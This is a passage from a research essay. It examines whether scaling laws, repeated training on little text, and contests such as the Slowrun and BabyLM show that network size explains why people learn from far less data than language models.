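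A negative mixed derivative means that adding parameters lowers the loss more when text is plentiful than when it is scarce, as it is for the brain. The effect within the grid is modest. Each tenfold increase in text made an extra parameter about 35 percent more effective, so a tenfold cut made it about a quarter less effective.

To capture this, Videau and colleagues added one exponent, k, to the additive formula:

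L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is the additive formula. If k is below 1, the loss rises more slowly as the sum grows, so when text is scarce and the sum is large, shrinking the parameter term lowers the loss by less. Kaplan and colleagues' formula is the special case where β is 1, E is 0 and k is 0.103. The fitted values of k were 0.31 to 0.45 on the two main grids.

With the constants from Meta's grid, increasing a model from 200 million to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.41 nats under the additive formula, regardless of the amount of text. Under the coupled formula, it lowers the loss by about 0.16 nats with a billion tokens of text and about 0.51 nats with 100 billion.

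Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to part of each grid and used them to predict the remaining runs. The coupled formula's predictions were also more accurate. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the grids, but its errors reached several percent at the corners, where model size and the amount of training text are most out of balance.

| Runs held out of the fit | Average error, additive formula | Average error, coupled formula |
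|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger networks | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more text | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer, beyond the grid in both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Meta's grid, larger networks | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| Meta's grid, more text | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Meta's grid, beyond the grid in both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

When fitted only to the low-compute runs along the edges of Meta's grid, the additive formula mispredicted the farthest runs by 14.6 percent and the coupled formula by 1.2 percent. A rival formula with nine constants did worse than the coupled one in most of these tests, so the coupled formula's advantage doesn't come just from having more constants to adjust.

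The strength of the coupling is less certain than its direction. On Hoffmann and colleagues' data, k was 0.77, and the coupled formula was only about as accurate as the additive one. On a grid of networks trained on computer code, k was 0.77 to 0.90. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in training settings partly explain these results, because a badly tuned grid can hide the interaction. E is also uncertain. On the Farseer runs, it fell from 0.45 to 0.03 when Videau and colleagues let k vary. This change hardly affects predictions inside the grid but greatly affects those at the size of a brain.

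### What the formulas say about saving text

The exponent k does not directly affect how much text a larger network saves. Two networks have the same loss when their sums A/N^α + B/D^β are equal, whatever the value of k. Coupling still matters because letting k vary changes the best-fit values of the other constants. The table applies each formula to the same case, a billion-parameter network matching the loss of a 100-million-parameter one.

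| Runs | Formula | Saving if the small network had 10 billion tokens | Saving if it had 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | coupled | 9.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | additive, corrected constants | 6.3-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Meta's grid | additive | about 8-fold | about 3.3-fold |
| Meta's grid | coupled | about 5-fold | about 1.7-fold |
| Farseer | additive | about 3.5-fold | about 2.2-fold |
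| Farseer | coupled | about 3-fold | about 1.7-fold |

These values are calculated from the published constants. Those for the last two grids are approximate because the constants are rounded, and 100 million parameters is slightly below the smallest network in Meta's grid. The teams also used different text and counted parameters differently, so the most reliable comparisons are between the two formulas on the same runs. In both grids, the formula that predicts better gives the smaller saving.

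In all six fits, a larger network needs less text, which supports the first premise of the size explanation. But none reaches the 14-fold saving that the explanation needs even for a hundredfold gap, and the savings are much smaller when the small network is short of text. Recent large models were trained on about 15 to 20 tokens per parameter, judging by the published figures for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. That is closer to the small network's 10 tokens per parameter in the right-hand column than to its 100 in the left-hand column.

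The additive formula's savings in the right-hand column are also suspect. The 2.6-fold saving with the corrected constants depends on a billion-parameter network training well on about 390 million tokens. That is just under 0.4 tokens per parameter, a range in which Besiroglu and colleagues found losses too high for the formula to fit.

### Remembering a text after fewer exposures

Tirumala and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger networks also needed fewer exposures to their training text to memorise a set share of it. They counted a token as memorised if the network's top guess for it, given the text before it, was correct. The larger networks memorised more before they began to overfit, and forgot less as training went on.

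This measure mixes memory with skill. A network can guess the last word of a common phrase without having memorised the sentence, and larger networks are better at such guesses. Morris and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *How much do language models memorize?* by training networks on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. They found that networks built like GPT store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Networks trained on real text began to generalise only after they had filled this capacity with memorised text, and their memory of individual texts then declined.

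Size could therefore help explain why people can remember a name or a fact after hearing it once. It is less clear that size would help people learn general rules from little data. At four bits a token, 200 million tokens hold about 800 million bits, which a network of only about 220 million parameters has room to store. A much larger network would never run out of space, so if networks generalise because their memory is full, extra size would remove that pressure. Experiments that train such networks for many epochs could test whether they learn general rules anyway.

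### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the input text, without any change to its parameters. This resembles an adult learning a new board game more closely than training does. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's predictions improve as it reads further into a passage, and that they improve faster in larger networks, which suggests that larger networks need less context to detect a pattern.

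In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, drawn from a collection of about 500 billion. This is a clean test of size because every network saw the same amount of text. Larger networks scored higher and benefited more from examples in the prompt. With examples, the largest network got almost all two-digit additions right, while the network with 13 billion parameters got about half.

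Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) later showed, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that much of the sudden jump in arithmetic came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose smoothly with size. Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the correct answers in the prompt's examples with random ones often did little harm. So the examples partly serve to show the network which familiar task to perform, and it may learn little that is new from them.

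Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger networks learn more from the examples in their prompts. They reversed the labels on these examples, so that positive film reviews, for instance, were labelled negative. Small networks mostly still answered according to the usual meaning of the words, while large ones were much more likely to follow the reversed labels.

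So larger networks learn better from a few examples, but when they have already been trained on far more text than any person reads. Videau and colleagues' results suggest that extra parameters are most useful when text is that plentiful. Frank observed that networks trained on human-like amounts of text could not learn new tasks from a prompt, which also suggests that this ability depends on a great deal of earlier training.

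## What the fitted laws predict for a network the size of a brain

A fitted scaling law gives a loss for any number of parameters, including sizes that nobody has trained. Patel used this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that unlimited parameters would cut the data a well-balanced model needs only about tenfold. He did not include the derivation, which is short and shows which parts of a scaling law the result depends on.

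### The ceiling on the token saving

In all the formulas from the language experiments, two networks reach the same loss when their sums A/N^α + B/D^β are equal. We write r for the ratio of the size term, A/N^α, to the text term, B/D^β.

Now let the network grow without limit while its loss stays the same. The size term shrinks to nothing. The text term can then grow until it equals the whole of the old sum, which is 1 + r times its old value. Because the text term is proportional to 1/D^β, it grows by that factor when the amount of text falls by a factor of (1 + r)^(1/β). So

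largest token saving = (1 + r)^(1/β)

Adding parameters can replace a lot of training text when r is large, because the network is limited mainly by its number of parameters, but it doesn't help when r is near zero.

For a compute-optimal network, the exponents alone fix r. Training computation is proportional to N times D, so a developer on a fixed budget can make the network 1 percent larger by using 1 percent less text. That lowers the size term by α percent and raises the text term by β percent. At the best balance the two changes cancel, which means that α times the size term equals β times the text term, and r is β/α. The ceiling becomes

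(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents, the factor is 1.84^3.51, or 8.5. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, it is 2.05^2.73, or 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" is a fair rounding of either.

The ceiling does not depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for a small balanced model and a large one. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of each exponent at 0.02, and changing either exponent by that much keeps the ceiling between 6.6 and 7.8.

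The ceiling would be high enough for size to explain human sample efficiency only if the exponents were much lower. If α and β were equal, a thousandfold saving would require both to be about 0.1, and a millionfold saving would require 0.05. In the corrected fit they are about 0.35. A low β raises the ceiling because extra text then helps very little, so even a small gain from size can replace an enormous amount of text.

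### What changes when size and text interact

Patel attributes the limit to the size and text terms adding to the loss independently. Videau and colleagues found that the terms interact, but the size explanation still fails because the coupling exponent k has no direct effect on the saving. They also proved that the best split of a computing budget meets the same condition whatever k is, so the derivation above still holds.

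Letting k vary gave larger exponents inside the sum on both main grids, and larger exponents mean a lower ceiling. Loss curves flatten slowly as training grows. The additive formula can match that only with small exponents or a high E, while in the coupled formula k can account for part of the flattening.

The table gives the ceiling under seven fits. The last column applies each fit to a network with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, close to Patel's guess for a current frontier model.

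| Runs and formula | α | β | Ceiling, compute-optimal network | Ceiling, 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, coupled | 0.74 | 1 | 2.4 | 37 |
| Hoffmann, additive, published constants | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Hoffmann, additive, corrected constants | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Farseer, additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | about 14 | about 4 |
| Farseer, coupled | 0.32 | 0.39 | about 8 | about 8 |
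| Meta's grid, additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | about 8 | about 6 |
| Meta's grid, coupled | 0.73 | 0.63 | about 2.7 | about 1.5 |

All of these are calculations from published constants, and the last four rows are approximate because the constants are rounded. On each grid in the table, the coupled formula, which predicts unseen runs better, lowers the ceiling for a compute-optimal network. But when Videau and colleagues fitted only the low-compute runs along the edges of the Farseer grid, which the table doesn't include, the coupled formula raised the ceiling slightly, from about 7 to about 9.

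The two right-hand columns differ because the fitted formulas give different ratios of tokens to parameters for a balanced network. Videau and colleagues compared these ratios one order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data. The additive formula gave about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled formula and a direct estimate from the measured losses gave 20 to 40. A network with 20 tokens per parameter has too little text under the additive formula but is roughly balanced under the coupled one, so the additive formula predicts a smaller gain from increasing its size.

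The figure of 37 is the most favorable to the size explanation that any of these laws gives, but it is still short of a hundredfold. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a network with 5 trillion parameters is far too small for 100 trillion tokens. The formula probably exaggerates this, given the bias that Hoffmann and colleagues found in Kaplan and colleagues' learning-rate schedule.

### Three cases

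The corrected constants give concrete predictions for networks that are closer to the real comparison between models and people.

For a frontier model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.0185 and the text term is 0.0158. Enlarging the model to 100 trillion parameters lowers the size term to 0.0065, so the text term can rise to 0.0277 with no change in loss. The larger model therefore needs 21 trillion tokens to match the smaller one's loss, 4.7 times fewer.

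If the brain is equivalent to 150 trillion parameters, the saving is 5.1-fold. At 1,500 trillion it is 6.7-fold, and with no limit on size it is 8.3-fold. The number of parameters per synapse matters little here, because a twentyfold increase in size already gives most of the possible saving. The enlarged network would still need about 100,000 times as much text as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood.

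**Enlarging a small model.** The savings are far greater for a network with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the recipe for the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models. Developers train small models on this much text because they are cheap to run afterwards. The network has nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, and its size term is 5.5 times its text term. A network with unlimited parameters would need only 1/166 as much text to reach the same loss, and one with 100 trillion parameters would need about 1/150 as much.

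Most of that saving doesn't require a network the size of a brain. A balanced network with 34 billion parameters, about four times as many, would reach the same loss on about 640 billion tokens, a 23-fold saving, and take less than a fifth of the computation to train. Growing from 34 billion parameters to the size of a brain adds only the usual factor of seven.

The argument about self-driving cars, whose networks have to fit on the car's computer, depends on this effect. In the language formula, a network with 8 billion parameters can never get below a loss of 1.99, and 15 trillion tokens bring it to 2.02. More text then barely helps, although a moderately larger network would easily get below 1.99. If driving follows a law of the same shape, the size of the onboard network could account for a hundredfold or more of the extra data these systems consume. Patel puts the gap in driving at three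 to four orders of magnitude or more, even after counting a teenager's sixteen years of everyday physical experience as training. Network size may therefore explain a good part of the gap for cars, but the constants for driving are unknown. The same reasoning doesn't apply to frontier language models, which are not short of parameters in this way.

GPT-3 shows the opposite imbalance. It had too little text for its size, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and even unlimited parameters would have reduced the text it needed for the same performance by less than a factor of three.

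The most important case is a brain-sized network, with 100 trillion parameters, trained on a person's text, about 200 million tokens. The predicted loss is 3.74 nats, of which the size term contributes 0.0065 and the text term 1.917. A compute-optimal network with the same loss would have about 54 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, and would train on 1.4 billion tokens. At this loss, a network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 42, compared with about 1 in 6 for the frontier model in the first case.

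The formula predicts that nearly all of the brain-sized network's parameters add very little. A network a thousand times smaller, with 100 billion parameters, would match its performance with only about 10 percent more text. Taken literally, this implies that a person could lose 99.9 percent of their synapses and learn almost as well. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and it would be odd for natural selection to maintain so much of it for so little benefit. Either the formula is badly wrong at this ratio of text to size, or a person's 200 million words are a poor measure of what the brain learns from.

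The prediction depends heavily on how experience is counted. If all the senses together supply 100 billion tokens, and a token of sight is worth as much as a token of text, the predicted loss falls to 2.02, the same as that of the 8-billion-parameter network after its 15 trillion tokens. On these assumptions, size and ordinary training would be enough for a person to match a small modern language model. But evidence from blind people suggests that a token of sight is worth much less than a token of text for learning language.

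Applying these laws to people involves conversion rates like these. In the online discussion *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big*, one participant objects that we cannot learn anything about humans from the law alone. We would also need to know how many parameters correspond to a neuron and how many tokens correspond to a second of life, and there is no principled reason to prefer one rate for experience over another twice as high. The first case showed that the size of the brain matters less than the conversion rate for experience, which matters a lot.

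### The saving against the gap

If the gap in sample efficiency between people and models is a hundredfold, a sevenfold saving from network size leaves a 14-fold gap unexplained. A 30,000-fold gap would shrink to about 4,000-fold, and a millionfold gap to about 140,000-fold. On a log scale, size would explain a little under half of the smallest gap and about a seventh of the largest.

Cutting the data needed sevenfold is a real contribution, and few single changes to a training recipe do as much. But none of the seven fits, even at the bottom of the range, supports the claim that a frontier model needs only more size to match human sample efficiency.

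### How far to trust the extrapolation

The corrected constants come from training runs on networks with 57 million to 16 billion parameters. A brain-sized network is about 6,000 times larger than the biggest of these. Even the frontier model used as the starting point in the first case would take more than 200,000 times the computation of the largest run.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much such forecasts differ between fits that match the same training runs. They took four sets of runs from earlier work, including the Hoffmann runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, and fitted the additive formula in the standard way, which starts a search from thousands of guesses at the constants and keeps the best result. They then looked for other sets of constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the computation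 of the largest run, with 20 tokens per parameter. The computation predicted to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

Some of that spread comes from poor searching for the best fit. The standard fits missed the best possible match by 2 to 180 percent, and more thorough searches generally narrowed the spread. But on artificial data, where Mlodozeniec and Frei could prove how good each fit was, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible match still differed 75-fold.

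At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a 14-fold to 146-fold spread in computation is a spread of about 4-fold to 12-fold in tokens, which is as large as the entire saving from unlimited size. The absolute predictions, such as 3.74 nats for the brain-sized network, therefore deserve little confidence. Forecasts close to E also deserve little confidence, because E has a standard error of 0.03 and the frontier model's predicted loss is only 0.034 above it.

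The ceiling should be more reliable, because it is a ratio in which E, A and B cancel. It still depends on the exponents, which also vary between equally good fits. Schaeffer and colleagues moved α between 0.20 and 0.48 just by perturbing the parameter counts. With β held at its corrected value, that range would put the ceiling between about 5 and about 17. Even a hundredfold ceiling would require more extreme exponents.

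A more serious worry is that the additive formula may have the wrong shape for a huge network trained on very little text. It predicts that as the network grows without limit, the loss falls to E + B/D^β, a floor that depends only on the text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) treats that as a mistake. Its own formula has a third term, for overfitting, that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. Under that formula, adding parameters eventually raises the loss, and an unlimited network trained on a fixed amount of text ends up no better than an untrained one. The formula was built to have this limit, and nobody measured it at such sizes. Still, the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out, which had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, also suggest that the additive formula fails when text is scarce. The brain-sized network has 200,000 times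 fewer tokens per parameter than that.

If overfitting sets in, the sevenfold ceiling is too high, but other features of the runs could make it too low. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, usually called the Chinchilla law, assumes that a network sees each token exactly once. D therefore represents both the amount of distinct text and the length of training. A brain-sized network that passes once over 200 million tokens has hardly trained, which explains some of its poor predicted loss. Repeated passes would help, up to a point that the formula cannot predict.

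The teams behind these grids also weren't trying to save text, so they chose settings that suited ordinary training rather than ones that would make networks learn as much as possible from each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) looked for more data-efficient settings using 200 million tokens, the amount of language that Patel assigns to a person by adulthood. With the standard recipe, networks eventually got worse as they grew. A recipe with stronger regularisation was an estimated 2.29 times more data-efficient than the best standard one.

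The calculation also compares networks at equal loss, but equal loss is weak evidence of equal competence. A brain-sized network could have the loss of a tiny language model, as predicted, and still be much more capable if great size improves abilities that barely affect average loss. There is no direct evidence that size has this effect.

### Patel's conclusion and Branwen's reply

Patel concludes from the ceiling that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether", and adds that different constants would not change the nature of the result. The table mostly supports him for compute-optimal networks, where the ceiling on the saving ranges from about 2-fold to about 14-fold. It supports him less well for a real model that is badly short of parameters by some fits, though even there the saving stays under 40-fold.

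Branwen, who proposes a different way of training in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, thinks the extrapolation proves very little. Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for the best use of computation, and they studied one older kind of network on ordinary text, with settings chosen largely by rule of thumb. In his view, their law gives at most a loose lower bound on how sample-efficient a network could be if trained differently. He compares Patel's argument to ruling out today's language models because an older type of network scaled badly in 2020.

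Branwen also says that researchers routinely improve sample efficiency around tenfold by combining several networks, training for many epochs and using heavier weight decay, a form of regularisation that steadily shrinks the parameters during training. He points to a result in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, in which a network with a newer form of weight decay trailed one without it for about 80 percent of the training run, then overtook it and finished clearly ahead. He considers a late crossing like this a typical sign of a better way of scaling that short experiments would miss.

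He is right that the ceiling applies only to networks that follow the fitted law, so it can't rule out a brain-sized network that learns from as much text as a person gets. But the crossing curves are weak evidence, because they come from a single comparison at ordinary ratios of text to size, and a method that overtakes another late in one run may not gain a larger lead as networks grow. Even if better training gave a tenfold gain and size a sevenfold one, the combined 70-fold gain would be close to the smallest estimate of the gap but well short of the thousandfold or more estimated from word counts.

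Branwen doesn't expect ordinary training to make good use of a brain-sized network, so his reply also abandons the idea that size alone explains human sample efficiency. Both he and Patel therefore think that people are on a different curve from the one Hoffmann and colleagues measured. Patel takes this as a sign that something other than size is missing, while Branwen thinks that great size, with the right training, makes the other curve reachable. Training runs that pass once through plentiful text cannot show which of them is right.

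## Experiments that train large networks repeatedly on little text

To put a network in roughly a person's situation, researchers train it repeatedly on a small, fixed body of text. These experiments measure how much repetition helps and whether extra parameters still help without new text.

### What a second pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained networks of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying how many times they repeated the text. Repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for about four passes, then became less useful. In the formula they fitted, four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are equivalent to one pass over about 10.6 times as much. The upper limit is 16.4 times as much, however many passes are made.

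In the same formula, parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the distinct text add less and less to a network's effective size, which never exceeds about 6.3 times that number. For a person's 200 million tokens, the compute-optimal size is roughly 10 million parameters. A brain-sized network would then do no better than one with about 60 million, and the brain's synapse count would not explain human sample efficiency.

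But the 2023 formula, which describes networks trained with ordinary settings, does not allow for the loss rising again after too many epochs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford team found this rise when they trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew of the problem and left most of the overfitted runs out when they fitted the formula. In the Stanford experiments, even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

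Diffusion language models tolerate far more repetition of their training text than ordinary language models do. An ordinary model predicts the same next tokens in every epoch. A diffusion model usually hides a random selection of tokens and predicts them from the rest, so its task changes on each pass through the text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the same crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, and it came earlier in larger networks.

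The larger networks got more out of the same text, which is a point in favour of size, but their abilities were still modest. A billion-parameter diffusion model trained repeatedly on a billion tokens scored just over 33 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25 percent. Ni and colleagues also found that a rising loss on held-out text did not always mean worse scores on tasks, so loss is a less reliable guide to task performance after many epochs than after one.

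### Size with enough regularisation

The Stanford team countered overfitting with weight decay far stronger than the usual 0.1. They chose the strength by searching for the best combination of settings at each size.

| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

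With these settings, the loss fell steadily as networks grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text. So the 2023 formula underestimated how well oversized networks perform. The two larger networks also did best with half as many passes through the text. This fits the idea that the brain's size helps explain human sample efficiency, since people hear most sentences only once.

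The fitted curve is

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* points out that the exponent, 1.02, is three times the one Hoffmann and colleagues found, and takes this as a sign that larger networks help more when training makes better use of the data. They do help faster, but the help also runs out sooner. With an exponent near 1, each tenfold increase in size removes about nine-tenths of whatever excess loss remains. At 1.4 billion parameters the excess is already down to about 0.04 nats, and a brain-sized network would gain that much and no more.

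The 1.4-billion-parameter network was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the best one trained by the standard recipe, and the team estimates that a network of unlimited size would be 2.29 times as efficient. Compared with a well-regularised network of 300 million parameters, unlimited size saves about a third of the text, much less than the sevenfold ceiling for a single pass through plentiful text. The estimate rests on four sizes at each amount of text. Repeating the runs with other random seeds moved the floor of 3.43 by at most 0.02, but this doesn't test whether the curve keeps its shape 100,000 times further out.

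Dividing the same number of parameters among several networks worked better than putting them all in one. An ensemble is a set of networks, trained separately from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks had a lower loss than the team predicted for a single network of unlimited size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size is 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. For the best ensemble the team actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text.

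Whether this supports the size explanation depends on whether the brain's 150 trillion synapses act like many half-independent learners. If they do, the ensemble results apply to the brain and the single-network floor does not. Even then, the saving in data is about fivefold. The extra parameters also seem to matter more during learning than afterwards. A new 300-million-parameter network, trained partly on text that an eight-network ensemble had written, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

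Ensembles helped more when the networks started from a well-trained model. The team took a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on ordinary text and continued its training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such networks, each trained for several epochs, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single network trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. This is a 17.5-fold reduction in data, although some of it came from correcting a poor choice of batch size (the amount of text used for each parameter update). Heavier weight decay did not help.

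### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest in this setting. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. One track has almost no limit on computation, while others allow a single eight-processor machine for fifteen minutes, one hour or two hours.

When Q Labs was developing its starting entry, a network with 1.4 billion parameters performed better than one with 2.7 billion without enough regularisation. Weight decay at 16 times the usual strength made the larger network the better one, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, helped further. The resulting larger network had a loss of 3.402, and averaging eight such networks reduced the loss to 3.264.

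The first entry in the fifteen-minute track had 300 million parameters and a loss of 3.428, only 0.026 worse than a network nine times its size. The two networks also differed in training time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it agrees with the Stanford curve that increasing size further helps little at this point. By late April, contestants had lowered the small network's loss to 3.332, below that of the original large network, by changing its architecture and training schedule.

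Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went furthest in increasing computation while keeping the text fixed. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter network in cycles, raising the learning rate sharply at the start of each cycle, then lowering it, and saving a copy at the end. Each new copy learned partly by imitating the previous copy's predictions. The final prediction is a weighted average of the saved copies' predictions. They converted losses into equivalent amounts of text by comparing them with the losses of networks trained in the standard way on 100 million to 2 billion tokens with nanochat, an open program for building small language models. The table uses the same conversion for the other entries.

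| Training on 100 million distinct tokens | Loss | Text that nanochat needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat, one pass | 4.73 | 100 million |
| 1.8 billion parameters, one pass | 3.80 | about 230 million |
| 1.8 billion parameters, four passes | 3.37 | about 400 million |
| 2.7 billion parameters, many passes, heavy regularisation | 3.40 | about 390 million |
| Eight of those averaged | 3.26 | about 520 million |
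| Best one-hour entry, late April 2026 | 3.20 | about 610 million |
| Eight networks of 1.8 billion parameters, 32 passes each | 3.05 | 1 billion |
| 480 saved copies, 960 passes in all | 2.99 | 1.3 billion |

The last row of the table shows a 13-fold saving in text, and the saving was 16-fold on three simple question-answering tests. But nanochat's one-pass loss is a weak baseline, and Mandal and colleagues' better architecture and optimiser more than halved the text needed even without repetition. Repeating the text and averaging copies of the network account for the remaining five- or sixfold saving, about what the Stanford team estimated for its own best recipe. Except for the first few hundred million tokens' worth, every gain in the table came from recipes that contestants kept improving from month to month, and the gains may grow further.

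Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with the corrected constants, predicts a loss of 4.58 for a network with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens, and 4.29 for an unlimited network. The measured one-pass loss of 3.80 is lower than either. The comparison is rough, because they used DeepMind's own mixture of web pages, books and other text and a tokeniser with 32,000 entries, while the Slowrun uses FineWeb and GPT-2's tokeniser, which has 50,257. A larger vocabulary generally means fewer tokens that are each harder to guess, so this difference probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The formula also comes from runs with at least 50 times as much text. Branwen was therefore right that the formula is a loose bound on what a network can learn from little text, but most of the improvement over its predictions came from changes in training, and very little from size.

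### BabyLM

Loss on web text measures only a small part of what a child learns. The BabyLM challenge gives contestants 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a harder track, and tests their networks on grammar, understanding and general knowledge. Much of the text is speech to children, dialogue, subtitles and children's books.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the best entries in the first edition used a modified version of BERT, a network that predicts missing words from the words on both sides. On the contest's tests, these entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried a curriculum, for example by presenting simple text first, as parents do. This was the most popular idea, but it rarely produced a high score. Entries that added images did not reliably score higher either. This is some evidence against richer data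 as the main explanation for children's efficiency, although still pictures capture little of what a child experiences.

Computation mattered more in the second edition. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, reported a strong relationship between training computation and average score, and networks that made more passes through the text did better. The organisers therefore limited contestants in the third edition to ten passes through the 100 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, no longer found that computation reliably predicted performance. The winners were a diffusion model, a mixture-of-experts model and a network that learned by reinforcement from interaction with a teacher model. As before, curricula were common, but changes to the architecture or the training objective worked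 better.

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) had a similar outcome with 18 teams. BERT-like networks won all three tracks, though an ordinary next-token predictor came third overall. One team did get a small gain from a curriculum, which raised its average on language-understanding tests from 59.7 to 61.0.

BERT-like networks and diffusion models both learn by filling in randomly hidden words, so these contests favour methods that create many different prediction tasks from the same sentence. The contests provide little evidence about the effect of network size. The organisers' strong baseline in the third edition had about 120 million parameters and 100 million words of training text, roughly one parameter per word.

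The contests also ran into the limit that Frank had described. Networks trained on so little text could not learn from a prompt, so Charpentier and colleagues dropped the idea of testing them that way. They cite evidence that the internal circuits for this skill form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children explain games to each other after hearing a hundredth as much language. No one has shown that a much larger network would develop the skill from less text.

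### Whether repetition makes the comparison fair

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists repeated passes over the same text among the ways to make a language model more sample-efficient. Steven Byrnes agrees that they help an engineer who has plenty of computers and little data, but he calls them somewhat off-topic when the subject is how people differ from current AI. He argues that someone replaying a memory is zoning out and taking in less of the present, so the replay replaces new data instead of adding to it.

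The Slowrun figures give this some support. Eight networks, each making 32 passes over 100 million tokens, process 25.6 billion tokens in total to match what nanochat gets from a billion. They use a tenth as much text but about 25 times as many exposures. The BabyLM organisers capped the number of passes, calling dozens or hundreds of repeated exposures developmentally implausible.

A reply to Byrnes asked whether people might run mental simulations that are mostly unconscious and orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes said he did not find that plausible and gave no argument there. Some replay does happen during sleep, when an animal has little new input to miss. Cells in a rat's hippocampus then repeat sequences from the day up to about 20 times faster than they first occurred. If replay at that speed filled an eight-hour night, it would cover a person's waking day ten times,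 about the number of epochs that worked well for the Stanford networks. But replay comes in short bursts, so the real figure must be far lower, and a few repetitions of selected moments are far fewer than the 256 passes in the Slowrun.

Byrnes's objection is stronger against ensembles trained for hundreds of epochs than against a single large network trained for eight. If the best number of epochs keeps falling with size, a large enough network might need only one or two. In the Stanford settings, the number of epochs halves only once, between 300 and 600 million parameters, and the learning rate and weight decay change at the same time, so this isn't enough to establish a trend.

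### Branwen's proposal

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen proposes that the brain is a vastly overparameterised network trained at a very high learning rate on a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences. He describes a trade-off between variance, which is error caused by accidents of the particular training data, and bias, which is systematic error that occurs whatever the data. On his account, language models have low variance because they train on enormous amounts of text, while brains have low bias because of their size, at the risk of high variance. In a process he calls catapulting, large updates to the connections would then throw the network out of solutions that merely fit its past experiences, until it reached one that generalises.

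Such a learner would do badly for most of its training, improve late, and remember few of its individual experiences. Branwen uses this idea to explain why people forget most of what happens to them, including nearly everything from their first years, and why they pass through long, awkward stages of development. Branwen also uses it to explain why people are hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that make an artificial network badly wrong. AI researchers have tried for more than a decade to eliminate such examples without success. Frank's finding that word learning speeds up in toddlers but not in small GPT-2 networks would also fit.

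Forgetting is the most interesting of these, because in ordinary training larger networks memorise more and forget less. Branwen's argument depends on the unusual training regime reversing that. The discussion of the essay offered some weak support from a few biographies, which suggested that people with extraordinary memories tend to be less original. Even John von Neumann, the great exception, thought others were more creative than he was.

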